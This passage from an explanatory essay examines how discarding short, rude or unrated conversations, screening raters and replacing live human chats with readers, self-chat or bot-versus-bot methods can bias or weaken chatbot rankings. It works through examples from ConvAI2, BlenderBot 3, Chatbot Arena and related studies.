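A short conversation can still produce a valid rating. For example, someone might say hello, get a nonsensical reply, give the chatbot 1 out of 5 and leave. The organisers found only a weak correlation between the number of messages and the score. A conversation of any length was about equally likely to get any score except 1, which was more common for short conversations. Deleting short conversations therefore removes a disproportionate number of the worst scores, which most helps the chatbot that drives the most people away.

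Some short conversations should be discarded. The Heriot-Watt team in the Alexa Prize removed those of fewer than three turns because many had started by accident. But evaluators can't tell from length alone whether a person left because of the chatbot or never meant to talk to it.

A "turn" sometimes means one message and sometimes a message and its reply. ConvAI2's paid conversations lasted 4 to 6 turns, and a sample in Dinan and colleagues' paper has five messages from each side, so a turn there seems to be a pair. In Finch and colleagues' study, 30 turns meant 30 messages in total. The "Bye" conversation has ten turns if each message counts as one, but three if a turn needs a reply from the chatbot. A rule requiring more than three turns would discard it only under the second definition.

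Researchers can avoid most of these decisions by setting a minimum length. Finch and colleagues told their students to continue for at least 30 turns, and the conversations averaged 30.3, so nearly everyone must have stopped as soon as they were allowed to. That left no short conversations to throw away, but length no longer showed how interested a student was.

Ji and colleagues enforced their ten-message minimum with a pop-up warning for workers who tried to move on too early. Their workers also wrote more than the people in ConvAI2's live conversations did.

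| | Median words per message | Median words per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues' workers who passed screening | 8 | 63 |
| Ji and colleagues' workers who failed screening | 6 | 48 |
| People in ConvAI2's live conversations | 4 | 28 |

Ji and colleagues credit their quality control with overcoming ConvAI2's problem of very short conversations, but even the workers who failed the quality control wrote far more than ConvAI2's participants. The ten-message minimum probably explains much of the increase, perhaps along with the pay. However, a minimum length does not ensure useful ratings, since workers whose ratings were useless still produced conversations of a respectable length.

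### Rude users and offence filters

Like some of ConvAI2's volunteers, some users of other public chatbots behave badly. In 2022 Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. The paper *BlenderBot 3* (2022) argues for such public releases on the grounds that paying crowd workers for conversations doesn't scale, and that paid conversations may not reflect what ordinary users are interested in. But some of those users try to provoke the chatbot.

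*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) looks at a sample of these public conversations. Crowd workers judged 31% of the users' messages poor, for example because they were nonsensical, off topic or rude. Of the poor messages, 42% were rude or inappropriate, which is about 13% of all the users' messages.

A later analysis covered about 13,000 individual messages and also assessed the chatbot's side. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports these shares of messages that crowd workers considered good:

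| | Users | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conversations | 75.4% | 85.5% |
| Adversarial conversations | 45.5% | 77.2% |
| All conversations | 66.3% | 83.1% |

Roughly 30% of the messages must have come from adversarial conversations to produce the overall figures. But the two kinds of conversation overlap a great deal in message quality. Nearly half of the user messages in adversarial conversations were good, and about a quarter of those in standard conversations were poor.

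A strict filter that discards every conversation with at least one poor user message would therefore delete far too much. If poor messages occurred at random in standard conversations, only 0.754⁵, or 24%, of those with five user messages would survive. Poor messages probably cluster in certain conversations, so the real loss would be smaller but still large.

People can also write poor messages in good faith. One of the most common faults among BlenderBot 3's users was ignoring what the chatbot had just written, which they did in 10.7% of their messages. Some of these users may have been trolls, but people also change the subject when a reply is dull or makes no sense.

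The same applies to rudeness, which depends partly on the chatbot. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots encouraged people who had posted toxic comments to reflect on their behaviour. In 21% of the conversations, the person cursed, dismissed the chatbot or tried to make it break its rules. The first wave of the experiment used three versions of the chatbot, and the second used two reworked versions. Excluding people who never answered the opening question, 29% of first-wave conversations contained hostility, compared with 11% of second-wave ones.

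An offence filter would have deleted 29% of the conversations with the first group of chatbots and 11% with the second. It would have removed the most evidence against the chatbots that annoyed people most. The people in the two waves may also have differed, which could explain part of the gap, and people with a history of toxic comments aren't typical users. Still, because of this risk, an offence filter seems better suited to choosing training data than to choosing ratings. Developers have good reason not to train a chatbot on abuse, but a ranking should include the opinions of people who lost their temper.

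### Reviewing conversations by hand

People who read the conversations can consider the context, but they need written criteria. *Multi-Level Feedback Generation with Large Language Models for Empowering Novice Peer Counselors* (2024) gives an unusually specific list. To get realistic examples of emotional support, the researchers went through an existing collection of conversations between people and picked 400. They rejected any that were off topic, joking, ungrammatical, largely about Mechanical Turk, or made up mostly of remarks such as "sorry, are you there". They also searched for words like "survey" and "button" to find and delete lines in which workers discussed how to finish the task.

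These criteria suit that purpose but would work very badly for ConvAI2. The researchers also rejected general chat about hobbies or having a dog, which is what ConvAI2 asked people for. ConvAI2's organisers noticed that people rarely write to a chatbot in complete sentences, so rejecting ungrammatical conversations would exclude many ordinary users. A team that borrows another project's criteria can therefore discard the conversations it needs.

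It also helps to report how many conversations each criterion removed. *The RLLChatbot* (2018), which describes an entry in the first Conversational Intelligence Challenge, starts with 2,778 conversations from the competition's early human evaluation. The chatbot's developers removed empty conversations, one-sided conversations and messages without a vote, which left 8,902 rated messages. They don't say how much each step removed. A message without a vote may be perfectly good, unlike an empty conversation, which contains nothing to judge. The organisers found that people voted on only about 15% of a chatbot's messages, so the last step may have removed far more than the other two.

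### Checking the raters

Another approach is to assess each rater, rather than each conversation, and either keep or drop all of that person's ratings.

Researchers usually rely on attention checks, which are tasks whose answers they already know. For the BlenderBot 3 sample, the researchers first gave crowd workers five conversations as a qualification test, then hid one with a known answer among the real ones. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* used its obvious bot for the same purpose.

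Ji and colleagues point out that a worker can pass a known good item without paying attention by giving everything a high score, and they say many crowd workers try this. A worker can likewise pass a known bad item by giving everything a low score. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, a reader who labelled every conversation "bot" would have passed.

Known items also fit poorly with live evaluation, because workers rate a conversation they have just had. Although researchers can't prepare that conversation in advance, they can prepare the chatbot.

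### A deliberately bad chatbot

Ji and colleagues hid their deliberately bad chatbot among the five real ones that each worker talked to, and randomized the order. Whatever the worker writes, the bad chatbot replies with a random line from its training conversations, after replacing some of the words with words from another conversation. It replaces three words in a line of 6 to 8 words, and four in a line of 9 to 15. The results include "I have broken have a job" and "do you do for you have?"

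After each conversation, the worker rates seven statements, such as "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting," by moving a slider between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree." Each rating is a number from 0 to 100. In total, the worker gives 35 ratings of real chatbots and seven of the bad one.

From these ratings the researchers calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing such a large difference by chance if the worker didn't distinguish between the two kinds of chatbot. If p is 0.05 or more, they drop the worker and all of the worker's conversations. To pass, workers only have to notice that one of the six chatbots is much worse than the rest. Those who give every chatbot a high score, or every chatbot a low one, fail. Workers don't have to agree with each other or with the researchers about how good any real chatbot is.

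| | Workers who passed | Conversations kept |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 173 of 249 (69.5%) | 1,075 of 1,525 (70.5%) |
| Repeat of the first run | 139 of 248 (56.0%) | 838 of 1,480 (56.6%) |
| Run with a topic supplied | 171 of 248 (69.0%) | 1,030 of 1,450 (71.0%) |

These shares leave out the conversations with the bad chatbot. The first two runs had the same design, but the pass rate fell by 13 points, which is too much to be due to chance. The crowd must have changed, so a team can't safely budget using somebody else's pass rate.

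The test can pass careless workers and fail careful ones. A worker who set every slider at random would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of passing. But a careless worker's seven answers about one conversation will probably be similar. Suppose a worker picks one random score for each conversation and uses it for all seven ratings. The bad chatbot has a one in six chance of getting the lowest score and the same chance of getting the second lowest. Either result would pass a rank-sum test, which Ji and colleagues used to compare chatbots, so this worker would pass about a third of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because two of the statements are negative (one is that the chatbot kept repeating itself), so a worker who leaves every slider in the same place contradicts themselves.

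An honest worker can also fail the check. The weakest real chatbots averaged about 29 out of 100 even among workers who passed. Someone who happened to get several of these chatbots might reasonably find all six conversations very bad, and the method would discard their ratings.

Some evidence suggests that the workers who failed were careless. Ji and colleagues compared pairs of workers who had talked to the same set of chatbots. When both workers had passed, the correlation between their ratings was most often between 0.6 and 0.7. When both had failed, it could take almost any value, much as if they had answered at random. If the comparison included the bad chatbot, some of the agreement among workers who passed was automatic, because they had all given it low scores.

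Workers' answers to a question about their chosen topic offer a smaller clue. In the repeat run, workers who failed chose the first answer on the list, "I like it", for 94% of their topics, compared with 86% for workers who passed.

### How repeatable was the ranking?

The correlation between the first run and the repeat is as high as 0.969 largely because the ten real chatbots differed so widely. The table shows their scores after adjusting for harsh and lenient workers. A score of 0 is a worker's average rating, and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The names refer to types of program.

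| Chatbot | First run | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Poly-encoder | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Bi-encoder with persona | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Memory network | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Memory network with persona | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Poly-encoder with persona | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Sequence-to-sequence | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| Sequence-to-sequence with persona | −0.20 | −0.26 |
| LSTM with persona | −0.22 | −0.22 |
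| LSTM | −0.24 | −0.20 |

The chatbots fall into a better group of six and a worse group of four, with average scores about half a standard deviation apart. The groups were the same in both runs. If we shuffle the repeat scores at random within each group, so that the two runs match only in which chatbots belong to each group, the expected correlation between the runs is still about 0.84.

Within the groups, the order was less stable. Among the top six, the correlation was 0.82. The poly-encoder came second in the first run, but the bi-encoder with a persona took that place in the repeat. The last three chatbots finished in reverse order in the repeat. Only three of the ten kept the same position.

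Ji and colleagues also tested each of the 45 pairs of chatbots for a significant difference. At the usual 0.05 level, the two runs led to the same conclusion for 37 pairs (82%). For the other eight, a researcher who had done only one run might have reported a difference that the other run didn't confirm, or missed one that it showed.

The method therefore gives good evidence about which chatbots are clearly better, and weaker evidence about how to rank chatbots of similar quality. That is still impressive, since the workers chose their own topics and the two runs used different conversations. A third run, in which workers discussed a topic from the chatbot's persona, correlated at 0.984 with the first.

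It is harder to tell how much of this is due to the screening, because Ji and colleagues don't report the correlation with the failed workers included. If those workers answered at random, their ratings would have narrowed the gaps between chatbots without favouring any of them, and the order might have been much the same. The correlation was already 0.959 without the adjustment for harsh and lenient workers, so that adjustment made little difference.

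### Answers written by language models

These screening methods target people who are careless, rude or in a hurry. But a paid worker can now paste the chatbot's messages into a language model and send back the model's replies, or have an AI agent do the whole task. The evaluation then records two programs talking to each other, and if the worker's program also fills in the score, that score doesn't reflect any person's opinion of the conversation.

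Machine-written conversations would pass most of the usual checks. A language model can easily write ten polite, grammatical messages that stay on topic. It should also easily identify "I have broken have a job" as strange, so it would probably pass Ji and colleagues' test more reliably than a tired person would. Stricter screening could therefore remove more of the real people and leave a larger share of machine-written conversations.

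Reading the conversations may not help much either. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* had readers classify customers as human or bot. The customers were real people, a language model with standard instructions, or the same model with instructions that researchers had refined to make it behave more like a person, for example by typing in lower case or answering only one question at a time.

| Customer | Readers' judgements of "human" |
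|---|---|
| Real person | 80.0% |
| Language model, refined instructions | 80.4% |
| Language model, standard instructions | 46.5% |

Readers couldn't tell the refined version from real people, and they took the standard version for a human almost half the time. A team that kept only the conversations readers judged to be human would also lose one in five of the conversations with real people. The study used just 16 readers and 87 conversations about shopping, and the researchers weren't looking for dishonest workers, so it doesn't estimate how common the problem is in paid evaluations.

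Software was better than readers at spotting the standard version. The researchers trained a program on 19 features of the customers' messages, such as their length and how often they expressed uncertainty. On the shopping tasks, the program's average estimate of the probability that a customer was human was 0.95 for real people and 0.11 for the standard language model. The refined version averaged 0.78, but the researchers had used this program's scores to refine it. A similar detector might catch workers who paste in a language model's ordinary replies but miss those who disguise them.

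Researchers who recruit students on campus know that each account belongs to a real person, which is harder to establish with anonymous crowd workers. They still can't be sure that the person wrote the messages. Finch and colleagues' students chatted remotely, through a link they could use for two weeks, and a student doing the same today could paste in replies as easily as any crowd worker. Having people chat in a supervised room would prevent this, but it would sacrifice much of the speed and low cost that made crowd work attractive.

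## What missing conversations do to a ranking

A conversation can be missing from a ranking because the researchers discarded it or because the user never rated it. Either way, each chatbot's average is based on fewer ratings and is less precise. The averages are also biased if the missing conversations were better or worse than those that remain.

### How many ratings ConvAI2 needed

Suppose two chatbots have n ratings each, and ratings of the same chatbot have a standard deviation of σ. The 95% margin of error on the difference between their averages is about

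margin = 1.96 × σ × √(2/n)

If the chatbots were equally good, their averages would differ by more than this only one time in 20.

ConvAI2 collected 100 ratings per chatbot, but Dinan and colleagues don't report the standard deviation. A reasonable guess is 0.9, because Smith and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.8 to 1.3 for end-of-chat ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, which has one more point than ConvAI2's scale.

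With σ at 0.9, the margin is 0.25. Lost in Conversation beat Hugging Face by 0.43, a clear win that Dinan and colleagues also describe as statistically significant. Hugging Face led Little Baby by 0.24, just inside the margin. Some of the organisers' other tables give these two chatbots 2.67 and 2.4, apparently because those scores don't include the correction for harsh raters, and that gap of 0.27 would fall just outside the margin. Whether Hugging Face's lead exceeds the margin therefore depends on the second decimal place, so it is best to treat the order of these two as unsettled.

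Comparing more chatbots also makes it more likely that two of them will differ widely by chance. Six finalists make 15 pairs, and if all six were equally good, the probability that at least one pair would differ by more than the margin is over a third. Tukey's method, a standard correction for this, raises the margin to about 0.36, which is still smaller than the winner's lead.

The next table shows what would happen with more or fewer ratings. The last two columns give the statistical power, which is the probability that an evaluation detects a real difference. They assume true gaps of 0.43 and 0.24.

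| Ratings per chatbot | Margin of error | Power for a gap of 0.43 | Power for a gap of 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 39% | 15% |
| 50 | 0.35 | 67% | 27% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 92% | 47% |
| 200 | 0.18 | Over 99% | 76% |

Halving the sample from 100 to 50 ratings per chatbot widens the margin by 41%. A lead of 0.43 would still count as significant, but the evaluation would miss a true gap of that size one time in three. After Tukey's correction the margin would be 0.51, and the winner's lead would no longer be significant. Even 100 ratings per chatbot were about as good as guessing for deciding which chatbot came second and which came third.

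Customers' ratings vary more, so more of them are needed. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* gives the scores for 3,608 conversations about films with Gunrock, the chatbot that won the 2018 Alexa Prize. Users gave a 5 in 44% of them and a 1 in 11%, and the standard deviation of the scores works out to 1.39. With that much variation, a margin of 0.25 requires about 240 ratings per chatbot.

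### Studies that start with too few

Many studies have too few ratings even before they discard any. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a large conference on language technology. In each comparison, people used a rating scale to judge a new program against an older one. People rated 100 items or fewer in 69% of the experiments, and more than 200 in only 18%. An item was usually a piece of generated text, not a whole conversation.

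To find out what such studies could detect, Card and colleagues simulated them, using several large sets of ratings to estimate how much items and raters vary. The most common design had three workers rate each of 100 items. With the variation typical of most of those data sets, this design had less than 80% power, the conventional minimum, unless the programs differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. On ConvAI2's scale from 1 to 4, that is 0.6 points, about 1.4 times the gap between the winner and the runner-up.

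Their main remedy is to have more people rate each item. That doesn't directly apply to live evaluation, where only one person took part in each conversation. A team that wants ratings from more participants has to pay for more conversations.

Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. Suppose the true gap between two chatbots is 0.24 and each has 50 ratings. The observed gap must exceed 0.35 to be significant, so any significant result in the right direction overstates the true gap by at least about 45%. If researchers publish only their significant results, many published improvements will be exaggerated. Card and colleagues looked for this exaggeration in their 117 comparisons and found that smaller studies reported slightly larger effects, but the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance.

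Many papers don't check whether chance could explain their results. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a survey by van der Lee and colleagues, who found that only 23% of papers on language generation reported a statistical analysis of their human evaluation. Most researchers also treat ratings as ordinary numbers, as if the step from 1 to 2 meant the same as the step from 4 to 5. Howcroft and Rieser ran simulations in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* and found that models designed for ordered categories were better at detecting small differences, especially when ratings varied a lot.

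Discarding conversations can leave even a careful study short of data. After Smith and colleagues excluded unsuitable workers, they had an average of 68 end-of-conversation ratings per chatbot. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error for the difference between two chatbots is about 0.34. When workers rated whether they would prefer their partner for a long conversation, the largest chatbot averaged 4.19 and a version about 30 times smaller averaged 3.97, a difference well within that margin.

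### When the missing conversations are different

If a server fault deletes every tenth conversation, regardless of its content or chatbot, the loss is random, and the remaining averages are a little less precise but still correct on average. The loss isn't random if people who dislike a chatbot leave before they reach the rating question, or if one chatbot tends to crash in long conversations.

Conversations can also go missing non-randomly for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinion. Smith and colleagues found that scores depended heavily on the day they collected them, perhaps because different workers were available. If one chatbot had been offline on a day when scores were high, it would have missed out on those scores for a reason unrelated to its quality. Smith and colleagues therefore ran all four of their chatbots at the same time.

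Discarding conversations can reverse a ranking even when researchers apply the same rule to every chatbot. In the following invented example, two chatbots have 100 conversations each, and the researchers discard the short ones.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Short conversations | 50, averaging 1.5 | 20, averaging 1.5 |
| Long conversations | 50, averaging 3.8 | 80, averaging 3.5 |
| Average of all conversations | 2.65 | 3.10 |
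| Average after discarding short ones | 3.80 | 3.50 |
| Discard rate | 50% | 20% |

B is ahead by 0.45 when every conversation counts, but A is ahead by 0.30 after the discards. The discard rule doesn't depend on the scores or on which chatbot produced the conversation. It still favours A, because A drove away half of its users, and discarding their ratings leaves only those from people who liked A enough to stay.

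A larger sample would make this worse. With σ at 0.9, the margin of error on A's false lead is 0.32, so a careful researcher would call the lead inconclusive. With ten times as many conversations, the margin of error would be 0.10 and the lead would look reliable.

If users are assigned to chatbots at random, short conversations that happen by accident, such as when someone opens the chat by mistake, should be about equally common for both. B has only 20 short conversations, so at most about 20 of A's 50 are likely to be accidents, and the other 30 need another explanation. Even if 20 were accidents for each chatbot and the researchers could remove exactly those, A would average 2.94 and B 3.50, so B would still win comfortably.

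The discard rate for each chatbot is therefore worth examining as a result in itself. With 100 conversations each, a gap between 50% and 20% is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is evidence that people were leaving A, and publishing only the cleaned averages hides it.

### Short conversations and the lowest score

Length and score are more closely related in the example than in real data. In the ConvAI competitions the relationship was weak, except that short conversations got more scores of 1, and in the Alexa Prize data of Shalyminov and colleagues the correlation was 0.11.

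Even with correlations this weak, a minimum length can distort the average score, because a correlation describes the whole range of lengths while the rule deletes only short conversations. Suppose half of all conversations are short, as they were in ConvAI2's volunteer and Toloka data. Let long conversations get each score from 1 to 5 equally often, and let short ones get a 1 in 40% of cases and each other score in 15%. Short conversations then average 2.5 and long ones 3.0, and the correlation between score and being long is only about 0.17. Deleting the short ones still raises the overall average from 2.75 to 3.0.

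If every chatbot had the same share of short conversations, this increase would be the same for all and the ranking wouldn't change. But if 70% of one chatbot's conversations were short and 30% of another's, their averages would be 2.65 and 2.85. After the deletion, both averages would be 3.0 and the real difference between the chatbots would disappear.

The way people form an overall judgement may partly explain the link between short conversations and the lowest score. Smith and colleagues had workers judge each reply as it arrived and then score the whole conversation. Judgements of later replies tended to predict the final score better than those of earlier ones, which suggests that people give more weight to what they read last. Someone who leaves in annoyance has just read the reply that annoyed them. Their score of 1 may be too harsh for the conversation as a whole, but it accurately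 records that the chatbot lost a user.

Length is also a poor substitute for missing scores. Its correlation with ratings is 0.11, so it accounts for about 1% of their variation. The length of an unrated conversation is therefore almost no help in predicting the score its user would have given.

### Ratings that nobody gave

Researchers who discard rated conversations can put them back and see whether the ranking changes. Unrated conversations have no scores to put back, but researchers can still work out how much the missing scores could affect the ranking.

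If a share r of the users gave ratings from 1 to 5, and those ratings average m, then the average for all users must lie between

r × m + (1 − r) × 1 and r × m + (1 − r) × 5

The lower limit is the average if everyone who left without rating would have given a 1, and the upper limit is the average if they would all have given a 5. The range is 4 × (1 − r) points wide, where r is the share of users who gave ratings. If half of them did, as was roughly the case in the 2017 Alexa Prize, the range is two points wide, and a chatbot with an average rating of 3.5 could have a true average from 2.25 to 4.25.

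Response rates can be much lower. *Rating Prediction in Conversational Task Assistants with Behavioral and Conversational-Flow Features* (2023) uses data from the Alexa Prize TaskBot challenge, a related contest for chatbots that help people complete tasks. Only about 10% of users left a rating, so the possible averages across all users cover a range of about 3.6 points on a scale that spans 4. The ratings were concentrated at 1 and 5, with a standard deviation of 1.55. The ratings alone can't show whether most users had strong opinions about the chatbot or users with mild opinions didn't bother to rate it.

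These limits are very pessimistic, because it is hard to imagine that everyone who left silently would have given the same extreme score. For a ranking, it is more useful to ask how different the silent users would have to be to reverse it. Suppose A leads B by L points among users who gave ratings, and the same share r rated each chatbot. B would be ahead overall if the silent users preferred it by more than

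L × r / (1 − r)

If half of the ratings are missing, A's lead of 0.3 holds unless the users who gave no rating would have preferred B by more than 0.3. If 90% are missing, a preference for B of just over 0.03 would be enough to reverse the ranking. A ranking based on a tenth of the users therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that the other nine tenths would have agreed.

The share of users who give ratings can also differ between chatbots. Suppose 60% of A's users and 40% of B's gave ratings, and those ratings averaged 3.5 for each chatbot. If the remaining users would have given both chatbots 2.5, the published averages would be tied, but the averages across all users would be 3.1 for A and 2.9 for B.

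### Why keeping everything doesn't work either

Keeping every conversation avoids biased discards, but it also keeps worthless ratings, which distort a ranking too. If half of the ratings are random clicks, spread evenly over the chatbots, every average moves towards the same middle value, and a true gap of 0.43 shrinks to about 0.22.

With 100 ratings per chatbot, half of them random, the margin is at least 0.25, so the gap is no longer clear. If the researchers could identify and remove the random ratings, each chatbot would have 50 good ratings and a margin of 0.35, and the gap of 0.43 would be clear again.

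Junk ratings do more harm when they are spread unevenly, because they can favour one chatbot. If a chatbot has 90 sincere ratings averaging 3.0, ten undeserved 5s like the one from ConvAI2's "Bye" volunteer raise its average to 3.2. This might happen by chance, or because friends of the chatbot's developers rushed through their conversations and rated it highly.

Rankings based on votes are also vulnerable. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites a case study in which Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of the votes in such a ranking with random ones. This could move two of the chatbots by up to five places.

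### How few conversations can decide the winner

Huang and colleagues studied the opposite operation, looking for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top of a ranking. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two chatbots, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking exactly.

On Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote for the better of two answers, removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed the leader. In those two votes, the runner-up had lost to chatbots ranked 43rd and 45th. On MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions with expert judges, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.74%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and the better questions made MT-bench more robust. A smaller lead is also easier to overturn, so the comparison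 doesn't isolate the benefit of using experts.

Losing two votes at random would almost never have this effect. Huang and colleagues looked for the worst case, and the first two chatbots on Chatbot Arena were practically tied. But the result shows that when the leaders are close, researchers who decide what to discard after seeing the scores can determine the winner with a few plausible-looking exclusions, even if they don't intend to and the discard rate rounds to zero.

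ConvAI2's result was much harder to overturn. If we treat the published scores as simple averages of 100 ratings each, putting Hugging Face ahead of Lost in Conversation with the fewest deletions would mean removing conversations in which Hugging Face got a 1. That would take 21 deletions, more than 10% of the two chatbots' 200 conversations, which could not plausibly happen by accident. Hugging Face may not have received that many 1s.

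A small discard rate therefore doesn't make a ranking safe.

### When a high discard rate is harmless

Discarding many conversations does little harm beyond reducing precision if researchers chose the rule before they saw the results, the rule ignores the scores, and it affects all chatbots alike. Choosing the rule early prevents researchers from trying several and keeping the one they like. Using a rule that ignores the scores keeps them from directly deleting unpopular opinions. But a minimum conversation length met both of these conditions and still reversed the ranking of A and B, so researchers also need to check whether the rule affects all chatbots alike.

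Smith and colleagues' screening comes close to meeting all three. They excluded workers who failed checks on their conduct during the task, and removed their ratings from all five evaluation methods, even those in which the worker had done nothing wrong. Otherwise, one method might have looked better only because its remaining workers were more careful.

The screening by Ji and colleagues required workers to rate a deliberately bad chatbot below the real ones, so it does use scores, but it doesn't depend on which real chatbot a worker liked best. It removed 30% of the conversations with real chatbots in the first run and 43% in the repeat, and the rankings from the two runs still had a correlation of 0.969.

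Ji and colleagues list the number of ratings for each chatbot, which allows a rough check of whether the screening removed conversations evenly. In the first run, the ten real chatbots each had between 101 and 114 conversations left after screening. In the repeat, they each had between 73 and 97, and the chatbot with the most had the lowest score. So the screening doesn't seem to have raised weak chatbots' scores by removing their worst conversations. The check is only rough because Ji and colleagues don't report how many conversations each chatbot had before the screening.

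Even equal discard rates don't prove that a rule is fair. An offence filter could remove 20% of the conversations from each of two chatbots, but one chatbot might lose conversations with trolls while the other loses conversations with people it had insulted. Reading a sample of each chatbot's discarded conversations would reveal this.

A high discard rate is a sign of a failed evaluation when the researchers can't state a rule for what they discarded, as happened with ConvAI2's volunteer conversations. Dinan and colleagues had collected the paid conversations separately, so the official ranking doesn't have the kind of bias that put A ahead of B. However, it reflects only the opinions of paid workers in chats of 4 to 6 turns.

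A ranking is also suspect if it changes when the rule for discarding conversations changes slightly. If one chatbot wins with a minimum of three turns and another wins with a minimum of four, the result depends more on the choice of minimum than on the quality of the chatbots.

### What researchers should report

Published papers often omit basic facts about their human evaluations. In Card and colleagues' sample, papers omitted the number of ratings per item for 34% of experiments and the total number of workers for 28%. For 7%, it was impossible to determine how many items people had rated. Without these facts, a reader can't calculate a margin of error, let alone judge whether conversations were discarded fairly.

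Researchers should state the discard rule precisely enough for someone else to apply it, including whether a "turn" means one message or two, and say when they chose it. Card and colleagues recommend writing an analysis plan and estimating the power before collecting any ratings. The discard rule fits naturally in that plan, and the power estimate should use the number of conversations the team expects to keep.

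The results should then show how many conversations each chatbot had, how many of them had no rating and how many the researchers discarded. An overall rate isn't enough because it can hide differences between chatbots. In the example of A and B, the overall discard rate is 35%, but one chatbot's rate is 50% and the other's is 20%.

Researchers should also publish the ranking both with and without the discarded conversations, with margins of error. If the two rankings agree, readers needn't worry much about the rule for discarding conversations. If they disagree, the researchers should explain why they trust one more and show some of the conversations that made the difference. They can also report how strongly users who gave no rating would have to disagree with those who did to reverse the order.

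Card and colleagues also ask researchers to share their anonymised raw data, which would let others try different rules, as they already can with ConvAI2's volunteer conversations.

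## Judging chatbots without a live human conversation

Live evaluation loses data whenever people leave early, skip the rating or type nonsense. Researchers can avoid some of these losses by replacing the person who talks to the chatbot, the person who judges the conversation, or both.

| Method | Who talks to the chatbot | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| ACUTE-Eval | A person, or the chatbot itself | Readers compare two conversations |
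| Spot The Bot | Another chatbot | Readers guess which speakers are human |
| ABC-Eval | A person | Readers label each reply |
| Simulated user | A language model | A program or a language model |
| Model judge | A person or a program | A language model |

### Comparing two finished conversations

ACUTE-Eval compares two chatbots using finished conversations. A crowd worker sees one conversation from each chatbot, side by side, with the chatbots' lines in colour and their partners' lines in grey. The worker then chooses one chatbot in answer to a question such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" A chatbot is ahead if it wins significantly more than half of the comparisons.

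Readers can compare a new chatbot's conversations with those an older one held years ago, so researchers don't have to run the old one again. But this method leaves out the participant's opinion. A reader can see that a chatbot asked the same question three times, but only the participant can report what it was like to keep answering it.

*ACUTE-EVAL* tested 13 wordings of the question and preferred those on which workers agreed most. Up to 86.7% of workers chose the same speaker when asked which was more interesting, but only 69.6% did when asked which was more boring. Each wording received only about 20 answers, all about one hand-picked pair of conversations, so even a gap that large could be due to chance. The paper also acknowledges that workers can agree on an answer without understanding the question as intended.

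The researchers then applied the method to three of ConvAI2's chatbots, using the conversations that ConvAI2's workers had held and scored. Readers preferred Lost in Conversation to Hugging Face in 54% of comparisons, and Hugging Face to the organisers' baseline in 55%, which is the same order as in ConvAI2. This shows that readers and workers judged these conversations similarly, but not that a new set of conversations would give the same order.

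### When a chatbot talks to itself

Holding the conversations takes much of the time, so the researchers also tried self-chat, in which a chatbot writes both sides. The table shows how often readers preferred the first chatbot in each pair.

| Pair | Conversations with people | Self-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation over Hugging Face | 54% | 81% |
| Lost in Conversation over the baseline | 57% | 60% |
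| Hugging Face over the baseline | 55% | 26% |

In self-chat, where each chatbot talks to itself, Hugging Face's chatbot fell to last place among the seven in the study because its conversations quickly degenerated. The other six kept the same order as in conversations with people. The researchers could identify Hugging Face's chatbot as the exception only because they also had the human conversations.

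Self-chat also produced clearer differences. Earlier participants' engagingness scores were available for nine pairs of chatbots and differed significantly in five. Readers' judgments showed a significant difference in only three pairs when they read conversations between chatbots and people, but in all nine when they read self-chats. More significant results aren't necessarily more accurate, though. A chatbot that sends itself into a loop looks terrible in self-chat, but a person might change the subject and never see the problem.

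*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), which introduced the first BlenderBot, used self-chat cautiously, relying on it for some early design choices and keeping conversations with people for the final stage. This saves time, but it can eliminate a design that people would have liked, as ConvAI2's automatic round nearly eliminated the eventual winner.

### Spot The Bot

In Spot The Bot, two different chatbots talk to each other. Deriu and colleagues collected 45 conversations for each pair of chatbots, each starting with an exchange (one message from each side) from a human conversation. For the persona chatbots, they cut every conversation after 2, 3 and 5 exchanges. Different crowd workers read each version and marked each speaker as human, bot or unsure. The researchers mixed in real conversations between people so workers couldn't assume every speaker was a bot.

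A chatbot wins a comparison if its mark is more favourable than its opponent's. "Human" beats "unsure", and "unsure" beats "bot". Equal marks count for neither side, so the win rate of chatbot A against chatbot B is

win rate = wins of A / (wins of A + wins of B)

A program combines the win rates into a ranking and groups chatbots that it can't reliably separate.

The three lengths also allow survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live after a treatment. Here a chatbot "survives" until a reader spots it. If a reader marks it as a bot after five exchanges, it became recognisable at some unknown point within those five. If the reader marks it as human or is unsure, it survived at least five. The researchers use many such judgements to estimate each chatbot's chance of still passing as human after a given number of exchanges. These estimates can distinguish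 a chatbot that is spotted immediately from one that is spotted later.

Deriu and colleagues tested three groups of chatbots. The persona group included three from ConvAI2.

| Chatbot | Win rate | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Blender | 75% | 1 |
| Lost in Conversation | 69% | 2–3 |
| ConvAI2 baseline | 64% | 2–3 |
| Hugging Face | 46% | 4 |
| BERT-Rank | 35% | 5 |
| Deliberately undertrained chatbot | 11% | 6 |

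Survival analysis ranked the chatbots in the same order. Readers also said which speaker was more fluent, specific and sensible. Chatbots that gave sensible replies generally survived longer, but giving specific replies made little difference.

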